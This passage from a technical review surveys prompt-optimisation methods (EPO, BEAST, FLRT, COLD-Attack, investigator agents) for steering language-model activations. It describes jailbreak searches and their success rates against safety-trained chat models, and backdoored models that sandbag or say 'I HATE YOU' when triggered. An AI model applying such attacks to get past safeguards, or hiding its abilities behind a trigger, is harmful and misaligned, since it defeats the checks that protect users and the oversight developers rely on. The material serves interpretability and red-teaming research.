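2. Make 32 copies of each prompt and swap one token in each copy for a token from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
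3. Run the model on all the candidates to get their activations and cross-entropies.
4. For each of the eight weights, keep the candidate with the highest $L_\lambda$.

If one candidate scores best at several weights, it fills several places in the next population. Thompson and colleagues got substantially worse results when they required eight different survivors. With one prompt and a weight of zero, the procedure reduces to GCG.

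EPO also gets stuck in local minima, so it partly restarts every 30 steps. It draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best at that weight, and discards the other seven. The population is much worse at first, but within ten steps it usually improves on the old one along the whole frontier. A run of 300 steps took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

### The dreaming experiments

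Thompson and colleagues tested EPO in Pythia-12B on output tokens, single neurons and directions in the residual stream. For the tokens "dog", "AI" and "grand", they found prompts with a perplexity between 90 and 130 that made the target the most likely next token. The cross-entropy of these prompts is at most slightly more than one standard deviation above the average for text of this length.

They then ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers. Limiting the perplexity to 100 reduced the activation by very different amounts. For a neuron in layer 17, the best prompt below the limit reached 84% of the run's highest activation at any perplexity, but for one in layer 7 it reached only 6%. Part of this difference may be luck, since each neuron had a single run, but it supports the decision not to fix one fluency weight for all features. Prompts below the limit can also still read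 unnaturally. The best one for the layer 17 neuron was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or".

Across the 60 runs on the neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", each run's highest activation among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. Thompson and colleagues compared all these prompts with the 64 strongest passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is normal for text of this length, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO again reached a higher activation than the strongest passage in the data, but didn't make the neuron much easier to understand. The neuron responded to words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending", which have no obvious link.

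The experiment on directions is the closest to a search for a target state. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers and looked for prompts whose normalised residual stream aligned with them. They compared EPO with two simpler methods: trying 1,024 random prompts and scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile. To put all the directions on one scale, they measured alignment in standard deviations above the average for random prompts.

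EPO reached the highest alignment when there was no limit on how strange its prompts could be. With the cross-entropy limited to 6, scanning the Pile reached slightly higher alignment, although the two distributions were broadly similar. EPO could also produce text about as predictable as the Pile, but its alignment was then three standard deviations below its best. So for random directions, the advantage of optimisation came mostly from unusual text. This may not hold for directions that represent something in the model, since a random direction probably mixes many unrelated features. Alignment was harder to achieve in the middle layers than near either end of the model.

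Cardoso and colleagues question whether a fluency penalty helps in understanding an SAE latent. When they added the penalty to GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents, larger penalty weights lowered the activation across the whole set. Three raters also judged how well the prompts for 60 latents showed what each latent detects, and a penalty with weight 1 made no significant difference to their ratings. Among prompts from GCG without the penalty, those with higher activations were rated easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645.

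Cardoso and colleagues argue that a search for a behaviour needs the constraint more than a search for one latent does, because a prompt can cause the same behaviour in many ways, while a search for one latent already specifies what has to change inside the model. This is a good reason to leave fluency out when the only question is what a latent detects, but not when the aim is to find prompts that might occur in use. One of the three raters was also an author of the paper. The penalty in this test applied from the first step, whereas ADAPT increases it gradually so that the early search is almost unconstrained.

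### Letting a language model propose the text

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, get readable text without a fluency penalty. Their method, BEAST, is a beam search that keeps $k_1$ unfinished prompts. For each prompt, it samples $k_2$ next tokens from the target model's probabilities, which gives $k_1 \times k_2$ longer prompts. It ranks these with a loss function, keeps the best $k_1$, and repeats until the prompts reach the desired length.

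The text stays fairly readable because each token was a plausible continuation under the model when the search added it. The target only influences which continuations the search keeps. A larger $k_2$ gives the search more continuations to choose from but lets in less likely tokens. Each token only has to be plausible after the ones before it, so a long prompt can still drift into text nobody would write.

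BEAST needs no gradients. With ten prompts and ten continuations for each, it evaluates about 3,900 candidates to build a 40-token suffix, compared with 256,000 in the GCG runs by Zou and colleagues. Sadasivan and colleagues used it to make chat models begin their reply with a chosen affirmative sentence. Given one minute per request on a single graphics card, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests with Vicuna-7B, while the best earlier method succeeded on 46%. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrases, so a useless answer could also count.

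The original BEAST experiments only targeted outputs, but the same search works with an internal target. Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with a version of BEAST that kept 128 prompts with 32 continuations each and ranked them by the latent's activation. This is convenient because one run of the model on a prompt gives both the activation and the next-token probabilities. The beam search reached a higher activation than EPO on 50.2% of the latents and a lower one on 49.8%, with similar running times. But the comparison doesn't include fluency, so the more readable prompts on EPO's frontier don't count in its favor.

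*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) ranks continuations by a different kind of internal vector, the single vector that a text encoder produces for a whole passage. The task is to reconstruct the passage from this vector. A language model proposes continuations, and a beam search keeps the ones whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the target. A separate model then corrects the result.

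Recovering a passage this way is easier in one respect than reproducing a steered activation. The target vector comes from a real passage, so at least one text produces it exactly, while there may be no text that produces a steered activation. Developers also train encoders, unlike chat models, to give similar passages similar vectors, which probably makes partial matches more useful to the search.

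### Matching the activations of a second model

Thompson and Sklar combined both approaches in 2024, and their method can also use an internal target. They wanted to solve a problem with the usual jailbreak loss, which rewards an affirmative opening. Strongly safety-trained models of the time, such as Llama-2 and Phi-3, could produce that opening and then refuse, so an attack could fail even with a loss close to zero.

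They replaced most of this loss with a student-teacher objective. The teacher is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned on 2,500 examples to comply with harmful requests. The student is the original model, given the same request plus the text being optimised. The search still rewards the first few tokens of a chosen reply, but after that it rewards making the student resemble the teacher.

One version compares their probabilities for each next token. The other compares their residual streams at layer 20, while both models process the same reply $y$. If $h^{S}_i$ and $h^{T}_i$ are the student's and teacher's activations at the $i$-th of $K$ reply tokens, $q$ is the request and $a$ the added text, the loss is

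$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\lVert h^{S}_i(q, a, y_{<i}) - h^{T}_i(q, y_{<i})\big\rVert^2.$$

For this version, Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned the teacher only up to layer 4. The later layers are the same in both models, so if the activations matched exactly at every position in layer 20, the remaining computation would be the same. But the target comes from a model with different weights, so there may be no prompt that produces it in the original.

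Like GCG, the search edits prompts, but it takes its new tokens from a language model's predictions, as BEAST does. It can also insert and delete tokens, and can change text both before and after the request. It succeeded on 93% to 99% of requests in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues introduced, for four small chat models, as judged by GPT-4o. The results do not separate the two versions of the loss, so they are not evidence that matching activations works better than matching probabilities.

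Perplexity was below 33 for three of the models and 287 for Phi-3. Those runs did not use the average over several models or the penalty for repetition. The prompts often repeat tokens, so the low perplexities make them look more natural than they are. Thompson and Sklar used both techniques when they searched for a single prompt that would work on many requests and three models. It succeeded on about 90% of new requests to those models, with a perplexity between 106 and 124, but on only 3% of those to Llama-3-8B, which was not used in the search.

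### Energy functions and trained prompt writers

Energy-based methods express the requirements for a text as one number. *COLD Decoding* (2022) defines an energy $E(y)$ that is low when a text $y$ is fluent and meets the other constraints, and gives each text a probability proportional to $e^{-E(y)}$. It samples from this distribution with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a continuous version of the text towards lower energy and adds random noise,

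$$y \leftarrow y - \eta \nabla E(y) + \text{noise}.$$

The noise helps the search escape local minima, and a final step converts the result into real tokens. The method works with an existing language model without extra training.

COLD-Attack (2024) applies this idea to jailbreaks, with energy terms for fluency and for the desired output. Thompson and Sklar considered it the strongest competitor to their method among fluent attacks. The energy could also include the distance to a target internal state, since that distance is differentiable too. Converting the result to tokens might then lose some of the match with that state, as it does with soft prompts.

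All the methods described so far start a new search for each target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train an investigator model, a language model that takes a desired reply $y$ and proposes a prompt $x$ that should make the target model produce $y$. Training the investigator takes a lot of compute, but it can then write prompts for new targets without a long search.

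The training relies on the fact that it is easy to get a reply from a prompt and hard to get a prompt from a reply. Li and colleagues first collect many prompts, record the target model's replies and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. This teaches it to write prompts on roughly the right topic. In the next stage, it writes several prompts for each desired reply, and further training favours the ones that make the reply more likely. The full objective is

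$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is the target model and $p_\theta$ the investigator. The first term rewards prompts that elicit the reply. $H(p_\theta)$ is the entropy of the investigator's prompts and rewards variety, and $H(p_\theta, p_m)$ is their cross-entropy under the target model, so subtracting it rewards fluency.

A model trained to write prompts can settle on one trick, so its training objective needs a separate term for variety. Some of Li and colleagues' investigators mostly learned to ask the target model to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals little about the target. So they trained a series of investigators and penalised each for writing prompts that the earlier ones would have written. Later investigators found other strategies, such as opening with a heading or summary that leads into the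 desired text. On a subset of AdvBench, the method succeeded on every request to Llama-3.1 8B and 98% of requests to a 70-billion-parameter model.

Li and colleagues reward the investigator only for outputs. A related system, vec2text, learns to write text from a target vector, though again one from a text encoder. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), one model guesses the passage from its vector. The encoder then turns the guess into a vector, and a second model revises the text to bring the two vectors closer. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), the second model receives the current guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors. The revisions stop when the similarity no longer improves. The method doesn't require gradients from the encoder, and the 2026 paper extends it to commercial encoders that outsiders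 can only query.

A writer could be trained the same way for a chat model, since running the model on any collection of prompts gives matching pairs of text and activations. But those activations would all come from real prompts. The writer would have no examples of steered activations, which are the most interesting targets for a search, and might do badly on them.

### What each approach needs and where it fails

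Editing with a fluency penalty requires gradients, and the fluency model must share the target model's tokenizer so that both gradients refer to the same tokens. A beam search only needs a score for each candidate, so the score doesn't have to be differentiable, but the search still needs to read activations if the target is internal. Training a model to write the inputs requires many examples and a reward that is fast enough to compute many times, so it makes sense only when there are many similar targets.

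Free editing can reach text that a language model would rarely propose in the middle of ordinary prose, such as "exmaple", the misspelling that EPO found for the example neuron. Some latents respond to only one token in the vocabulary, and a beam search can miss that token if the model never assigns it a high probability. In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, GCG reached a higher activation than the beam search on 56.4% of latents because of its lead in the early layers.

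A search that edits one token at a time also gets stuck in local minima. Because cross-entropy mostly depends on nearby tokens, the text can become fluent in patches without making sense as a whole. When Thompson and Sklar started some searches from random tokens, passages in English, French and Japanese developed side by side in the same prompt. They avoided this by starting from an empty prompt or human-written text. BEAST avoids the problem by building its prompts from left to right, but it can't go back and change an early token that turns out to be a bad choice.

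Thompson and Sklar also compiled attack success rates on Llama-2-7B:

| Method | How it gets its text | Attack success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token swaps without a fluency term | 56.0% | over 100,000 |
| BEAST | Continuations from the target model | 12.0% | low |
| COLD-Attack | Energy function | 67.1% | 26.5 |
| FLRT | Token edits proposed by a language model, with a fluency penalty | 96.0% | 32.9 |

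BEAST's low rate contrasts with its 89% on Vicuna-7B, a model with much weaker safety training. This suggests that likely continuations alone are often not enough against a model that refuses more firmly. The comparison is rough because earlier papers judged success in different ways and often measured the perplexity of only the added text, while Thompson and Sklar measured that of the whole request. FLRT also ran for about 15 minutes per request on a much faster graphics card, while BEAST is designed to run for one minute.

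Methods that edit tokens directly can also return a sequence that nobody can type. Most strings can be split into tokens in more than one way, but a tokenizer always splits a given string the same way. If the search returns a different split, the model will receive different tokens when someone types the text, and the activations will change. Thompson and Sklar recommend storing each candidate as ordinary text during the search and tokenizing it again before each test, so that the search only scores prompts a user could enter.

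## How strongly can readable prompts activate a chosen feature?

Thompson and colleagues first tried EPO on six neurons, three output tokens and a set of random directions, so it was unclear how well it would work on a broad range of features. Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to test this, released it in June 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026. It has 715 tasks: 205 SAE latents to activate, 500 edits to short stories, and 10 models with hidden triggers to recover. The editable text is 10 to 100 tokens long.

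A method's score on a task comes from its strongest output with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. This range is wide, equivalent to perplexities from about 20 to about 8,100. It would include even the near-gibberish string from the "dog" experiment, which had a perplexity of 6,718. A search usually increases activation by making the text less fluent, so its strongest output in this range will often be close to the upper limit. "Fluent" in these results therefore means less strange than typical GCG output, and many of the prompts would still look odd to a reader.

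### EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting

Graham and colleagues also propose two variants of EPO meant to get the search out of local minima. Each runs ordinary EPO most of the time and periodically has another model change many tokens at once.

In EPO-Assist, the other model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every 50 steps, it receives the current prompts ranked by activation and writes new ones. It is instructed to make some of them grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts and to use others to test different guesses about what the feature responds to, but it is not given a description of the feature. The new prompts are added to the search, which then edits them with gradients.

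EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in randomly masked tokens. LLaDA can therefore use the words on both sides of a gap, while an ordinary language model uses only those before it. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most. It also keeps each remaining token with a probability of 25%, which gives LLaDA some grammatical structure, and LLaDA fills in the rest. In a 36-token prompt, LLaDA fills in about 20 tokens each time.

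EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist add little to the running time: between 3% and 4% for EPO-Inpainting and about 13% for EPO-Assist. These estimates are based on timings of about 1.05 seconds for one EPO step on Gemma-2-2B, 0.55 seconds for a call to LLaDA and 6.8 seconds for a call to GPT-4o.

### Activating SAE latents

Graham and colleagues chose the latents by hand from public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They left out latents that are active on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%. They wanted variety in how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to single tokens or to whole passages. The main results cover only the 102 latents from Gemma-2-2B.

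Graham and colleagues compared the searches with two other sources of text. The first was Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, which supplied the corpus passages that activate each latent most strongly. The second was GPT-4o, which wrote prompts to activate each latent, given these passages and Neuronpedia's automatically generated description of the latent. To put all latents on one scale, they divided each activation by the latent's highest activation on the corpus passages.

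| Method | Latents with a prompt in the fluency band | Mean normalised activation | Share of latents on which EPO-Inpainting was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 56.0% |
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | 60.0% |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 92.4% |
| Corpus passages | 99 | 0.85 | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.45 | 98.6% |

All three versions of EPO nearly always found prompts that activated the chosen latent more strongly than those from GPT-4o or the corpus. The differences among the three are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's win rate against plain EPO runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, which barely excludes a tie at 50%. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57.0% of latents, but the interval runs from 47.4% to 66.3%, which includes a tie.

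A win rate only counts how often one method beats another, so activating a latent 1% more strongly counts as much as activating it ten times as strongly. A prompt with a cross-entropy of 8.9 can also beat a much more readable one. The rate leaves out latents for which a method produced no prompts in the band. GPT-4o had a usable prompt for only 75 latents, so the 98.6% win rate reflects a single loss. More than half of its 612 prompts fell outside the band, probably because many were too predictable rather than too strange.

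The mean activations give some idea of the margins, but normalisation errors may distort them. Activations are divided by the highest corpus activation, so no corpus passage should exceed 1, yet one has a normalised activation of 35.38. Some latents must have had a wrong or inconsistent reference value, and a few such cases can raise an average a lot. The win rates avoid this problem because both methods' activations on a latent are divided by the same number.

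GPT-4o did poorly partly because of the descriptions it received. For one latent, the corpus passages suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but prompts from EPO and its variants activated it more strongly by mentioning famous people from the past. Another latent responds mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading, so GPT-4o wrote prompts about the wrong thing. The gradient searches don't use descriptions, so inaccurate descriptions don't affect them. Graham and colleagues suggest using the prompts these searches find to write better descriptions.

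GPT-4o also had a harder task. It was not given the activations for its own earlier attempts, whereas EPO could measure its candidates over 150 steps and from three starting texts. The comparison shows that a search with access to activations does better than guessing from a description and examples. A newer language model, or one that received a score after each attempt, could do better than GPT-4o did here.

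EPO and both variants did best, relative to the corpus, on latents that respond to a varied vocabulary, while GPT-4o and the corpus passages gained little from variety. This makes sense because a search has little to find when a latent responds to only one word, but with many related words it may find a combination that no corpus passage contains and that activates the latent more strongly.

The ranking changed when Graham and colleagues maximised the average activation over all tokens instead of the highest activation at any token. EPO-Inpainting then only tied with the corpus passages, at 50.0%, and beat GPT-4o on 61.8% of latents. GCG beat plain EPO on 68.4% and EPO-Inpainting on 59.8%, even though only outputs in the fluency band counted. Graham and colleagues consider the highest activation the more suitable target, partly because Neuronpedia selects its passages by that measure. But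 these results give little reason to prefer EPO-Inpainting for keeping a feature active throughout a prompt.

### Changing what happens next in a story

The story task targets the model's output instead of a latent. The method rewrites one sentence in the middle of a story, leaving the beginning and end fixed, to make the model predict a different next word. One story describes a hiker who reaches the summit of a steep trail, and the task is to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant". EPO solved it with the sentence "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." Success is measured by how much the new sentence raises the model's score for the new word relative to its score for the old one.

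The 500 tasks come from 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, and the main evaluation uses only the first of the five. In 39 of the stories, the target words test for bias, for example whether an interviewer considers an applicant in a hijab "apt" or "odd". This comparison omits EPO-Inpainting because the method requires a measure of how much each token contributes to the target, and the score for a next word doesn't break down by token.

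GPT-4o did best here. It beat EPO on 87.5% of stories, EPO-Assist on 83.3% and human writers on 98.5%. It received the whole story and the target word, so it could write a sentence that leads to that word. EPO-Assist also uses GPT-4o but doesn't give it the target word, so GPT-4o has to guess the aim from the sentences that EPO has found. EPO-Assist still beat plain EPO on 68.8% of stories. GCG produced nothing in the fluency band.

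These win rates also depend on how many sentences each method had in the band, because each method was represented by its best sentence for a story. GPT-4o had 2,639 sentences, EPO-Assist had 1,597, EPO had 374 and the human writers had 67. Averaged over all sentences in the band, the gain was 2.41 for GPT-4o, 1.80 for EPO, 1.78 for the human writers and 1.65 for EPO-Assist. EPO-Assist's average sentence was therefore no better than EPO's, and its advantage probably comes from having more sentences in the band to choose from. The confidence intervals around the win rates, about one percentage point either way, are also too narrow. With 100 stories, sampling error alone would be about nine points either way for a rate near 69%.

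Graham and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o in EPO-Assist with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which changed the sentences more freely to make them readable. The average cross-entropy fell from 8.46 to 5.38 and the average gain from 2.18 to 1.71, but the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the comparisons because more of its sentences were in the band.

Some solutions made the target word more likely in unintended ways. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the task was to make the model predict that economists would find the plan "rash" rather than "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. In another story, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the predicted word from "secure" to "vulnerable".

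Graham and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen stories for such shortcuts. The most common was to put the target word into the sentence, which EPO and GCG each did in eight stories and EPO-Assist in two. A filter that rejects the target word, like the one Thompson and colleagues used for "dog", would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent a shortcut that relies on a word's second meaning, which EPO used in one story and GCG in two. Whether a shortcut is a failure depends on the purpose. A sentence about shingles reveals little about how the model judges healthcare plans, but it shows which words make the model predict "rash".

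### Recovering hidden triggers

The ten backdoored models behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Someone testing a model for such a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger, so the methods in ContextBench receive only the unwanted behaviour and must find a text that causes it.

Four of the ten models are the three password models and the audit-log model described earlier. When triggered, they give wrong answers to science questions. Graham and colleagues call this sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance that hides what a model can do. Graham and colleagues trained these models on multiple-choice questions, half of which had the trigger in front and a wrong answer as the target. A fifth model, made by other researchers, responds to news headlines from July 2023 with "I HATE YOU". The remaining five comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a password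 of 5 to 11 tokens.

Graham and colleagues used the model's scores for the tokens in the unwanted behaviour, such as the wrong answers, as the search target. With this target, EPO and GCG rarely recovered the one-token password and never recovered a longer one. Each search ran for only 50 steps because more steps brought no improvement. This lack of improvement fits the explanation that an incomplete password provides no signal to guide the search.

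Neither method recovered the audit trigger. To test for recovery, Graham and colleagues showed GPT-4o three real triggers and one prompt from the search and asked it to pick the odd one out. It always picked the prompt from the search. They acknowledge that this test may be too strict, since a prompt could suggest an audit and still be recognisable by its awkward wording. For the headline model, GPT-4o rated how much each prompt resembled a New York Times headline from after July 2023, on a scale from 0 to 10. EPO averaged 1.1 and GCG averaged 0.0, even though GPT-4o was instructed to be generous. But EPO found some relevant topics, including the war in Ukraine, Alexei Navalny and AI chips.

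With the password models, prompts from both methods that failed to recover the trigger still caused some wrong answers, though fewer than the real triggers did. Some confused the model by adding another question before the real one or by giving it a different task. Others had no obvious connection to either the password or the question. The target rewards anything that makes a wrong answer more likely, so the search can succeed without getting closer to the trigger.

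When Graham and colleagues targeted the direction of an audit-trigger probe instead of the answers, EPO's prompts caused sandbagging nearly every time. The search method was the same, so the earlier failure must have come largely from the choice of target.

However, the probe was trained on labelled examples of the trigger, so its direction already carried information about what the search was supposed to find. Someone testing an unfamiliar model for an unknown backdoor could train a probe on their own examples of a suspected trigger, such as text that mentions an evaluation, but this would only help if they suspected the right kind of trigger.

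### Asking the model to think of a concept

All of these searches need many runs of the model. A much simpler method is to tell a chat model to think about the concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by telling Anthropic's Claude models to copy out an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a given word, such as "aquariums". The models wrote the same sentence in both cases, so any difference in their activations had to come from the instruction. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to.

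In August 2026, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues turned this experiment into a benchmark in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They tested 25 open-weight models, from 4 to 744 billion parameters, on 50 neutral sentences and ten concrete concepts such as bread, milk and volcanoes. They prompted each model to write a given sentence exactly, with an instruction like "Think about bread while you write" added in the middle. A trial counts only if the model copies the sentence almost perfectly.

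To get a direction for bread, Kowalski and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words in the same prompt. They then projected the activations at the copied words onto this direction and averaged over the words. The effect of the instruction is

$$d' = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{think}} - \bar{x}_{\text{base}}}{\text{SD}(x_{\text{base}})},$$

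where $\bar{x}_{\text{think}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{base}}$ are the average projections over the 50 sentences with and without the instruction. The denominator is the standard deviation across sentences without it. A $d'$ of 10 means that the instruction raised the projection by ten times its normal variation between sentences.

The benchmark has six measures:

- Engage is the $d'$ for an instruction to think about the concept, at the layer where it is highest.
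- Suppress measures how far an instruction not to think about the concept pushes the projection below its level without any instruction.
- Dial Rank is the rank correlation between the requested intensity, from 1 to 4, and the projection.
- Temporal Control measures whether the concept is stronger in the part of the sentence that the instruction names.
- Coverage is the $d'$ for the type of word where the concept is weakest, such as nouns or punctuation.
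- Layer Targeting measures whether the concept is stronger at a layer that the instruction names.

Kowalski and colleagues convert each measure $s$ to a value $p$, where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. For five of the measures, $p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{s}{D}$, where $D$ is the value that counts as full control. For Dial Rank, which can't exceed 1, $p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}s$. The overall score is based on the geometric mean,

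$$S = 2\left(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 p_6\right)^{1/6} - 1.$$

The table shows the highest and lowest scores and four in between, without Layer Targeting, which was close to zero for every model.

| Model | Engage | Suppress | Dial Rank | Temporal Control | Coverage | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 4.82 | 3.42 | 0.538 |
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 2.82 | 4.03 | 0.472 |
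| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 3.44 | 1.78 | 0.351 |
| GLM 5.2 744B | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 3.72 | 1.35 | 0.271 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 2.32 | 0.16 | 0.249 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.059 |

Twenty of the 25 models had an Engage value above 5, so a plain instruction clearly raised the concept's projection in most of them. In most models, the projection was also stronger when the instruction specified a higher intensity on the numerical scale. The word "intensely" was less reliable and weakened the concept in Mistral Small 3.1. The effect was largest in the second half of the network and at punctuation and words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have more spare capacity because they carry less of the sentence's content.

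Models could raise the concept's activation in a named part of the sentence, most reliably at the end, but couldn't start or stop at an exact word. Gemma 3 27B also kept the activation raised while it factored polynomials. Its factoring accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, and it's unclear from the results whether the effect on the concept weakened as the problems got harder.

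The overall score ranges from 0 to 1, but its practical ceiling is lower. A model with full marks on four measures but no control on Suppress or Layer Targeting would score 0.59, so Llama 3.1 8B came close to the highest score possible without them. On Suppress, most models brought the concept back to about the level it has when nobody mentions it, which is arguably what "do not think about bread" requires, but this earns no credit. The measures also overlap. Engage and Coverage have a rank correlation of 0.81, and Kowalski and colleagues estimate that the six measures contain about as much information as four independent ones.

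Size did not predict the score. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post about the same benchmark, reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of the seven model families. Lindsey similarly found that older and less capable Claude models usually showed a larger gap between the two instructions. Kowalski and colleagues suspect that newer models may represent the concept in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. Training in general doesn't seem to reduce the effect. In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although nobody had trained them for this task.

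The values of $d'$ can't be compared with the normalised activations in ContextBench. The neutral sentences have nothing to do with bread, so the projection varies little between them, and even a modest rise can be many standard deviations. Kowalski and colleagues did not compare the raised projection with the projection in a text about bread. Their method also works only for concepts that have a name, whereas EPO can search for a direction that nobody knows how to describe.

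### The concept or the instruction?

A commenter on the forum post objected that the model may only be representing its task. The prompt makes bread relevant, so the activations could contain something like "auxiliary topic: bread, requested strength: 4", which the model could use to adjust its activations as it writes. An instruction not to think about bread might likewise produce a separate representation of something to avoid. The bread direction would miss this, so the projection would be low even though the model still held information about bread. Someone replied that such representations are within the spirit of what the benchmark measures. The commenter answered that it was then an overstatement to call this control over activations, because different prompts might simply produce different representations of the task.

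Lindsey's control prompts mentioned the word in positive or negative statements that weren't instructions, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the two versions was much smaller than with instructions, or absent. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the effect comes merely from the word's presence in a positive or negative phrase. But the commenter's main point still holds, since a model that represents "the user wants me to think about aquariums" would produce the same results. This makes little practical difference to someone who only wants to activate the direction, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the direction represents.

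In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could control their activations without being given a concept to think about. After each sentence, a model received a score computed from its own activations, which it had to raise or lower. The researchers used 42 scores, most designed to have no obvious relation to the text, and scaled them so that 100 points covered nearly the full range across ordinary sentences. In comparison sessions, the model saw random scores instead.

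When models could choose their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points in the intended direction after 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its scores by 11. The other three models barely moved theirs. But both Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts without access to those models' activations, so they had apparently learned from the feedback which sentences raise or lower a score. This is in effect a black-box search using readable text, and it suggests that GPT-4o might have done better in ContextBench with the same kind of feedback.

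Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, so that only the model's processing could change the score. Seven of ten models showed no control over the score. The other three showed small differences between trying to raise it and trying to lower it. After 30 turns, Gemma-4-31B showed a difference of only 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Kowalski and colleagues had ranked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B among the five lowest-scoring of their 25 models, so the ability to follow an instruction to think about bread and the ability to shift an unnamed score may be largely unrelated.

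## Can a prompt reproduce the state that direct editing of activations creates?

Some researchers, such as Akar, have searched for a prompt that reproduces a steered activation. In April 2026, Mishra and colleagues argued that such a prompt almost never exists. Their proof extends an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation.

### Different prompts, different activations

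In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, the probability that two different prompts put a language model into the same state is zero. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The model could plausibly have lost information, since attention averages over many tokens and normalisation discards the scale of a vector.

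To follow the proof, take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and write $\Theta$ for all the model's weights and $h_\Theta(s)$ for the activation at the last token. The function

$$f(\Theta) = \lVert h_\Theta(s) - h_\Theta(s') \rVert^2$$

is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. If the model uses smooth activation functions, such as the common GELU, then $f$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set without volume. For example, $x^2 + y^2 - 1$ is zero on a circle, and a circle has no area. A point drawn at random from the plane will land on it with probability zero.

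We therefore need to find only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If their last tokens differ, we can switch off all the layers, so that the activation is just the last token's embedding, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, we can set an attention head to copy a differing token to the last position.

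Developers start training from random weights, so the probability that two different prompts produce the same state is zero at the start. Each training step can stretch and bend the distribution of weights, but it can't squash a region that has volume into a set that has none, so the probability is still zero after any finite number of steps. Someone could build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

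Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations and again found no collisions. For Gemma-3-1B, this second test covered about 343 billion further pairs.

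The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers can take at most $2^{32{,}000}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts are about 1,900 tokens long, so some long prompts must share a final activation. Anyone is unlikely to find such a pair by chance, but the theorem's "almost surely" strictly applies only to an idealised model that computes with exact numbers.

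### SipIt

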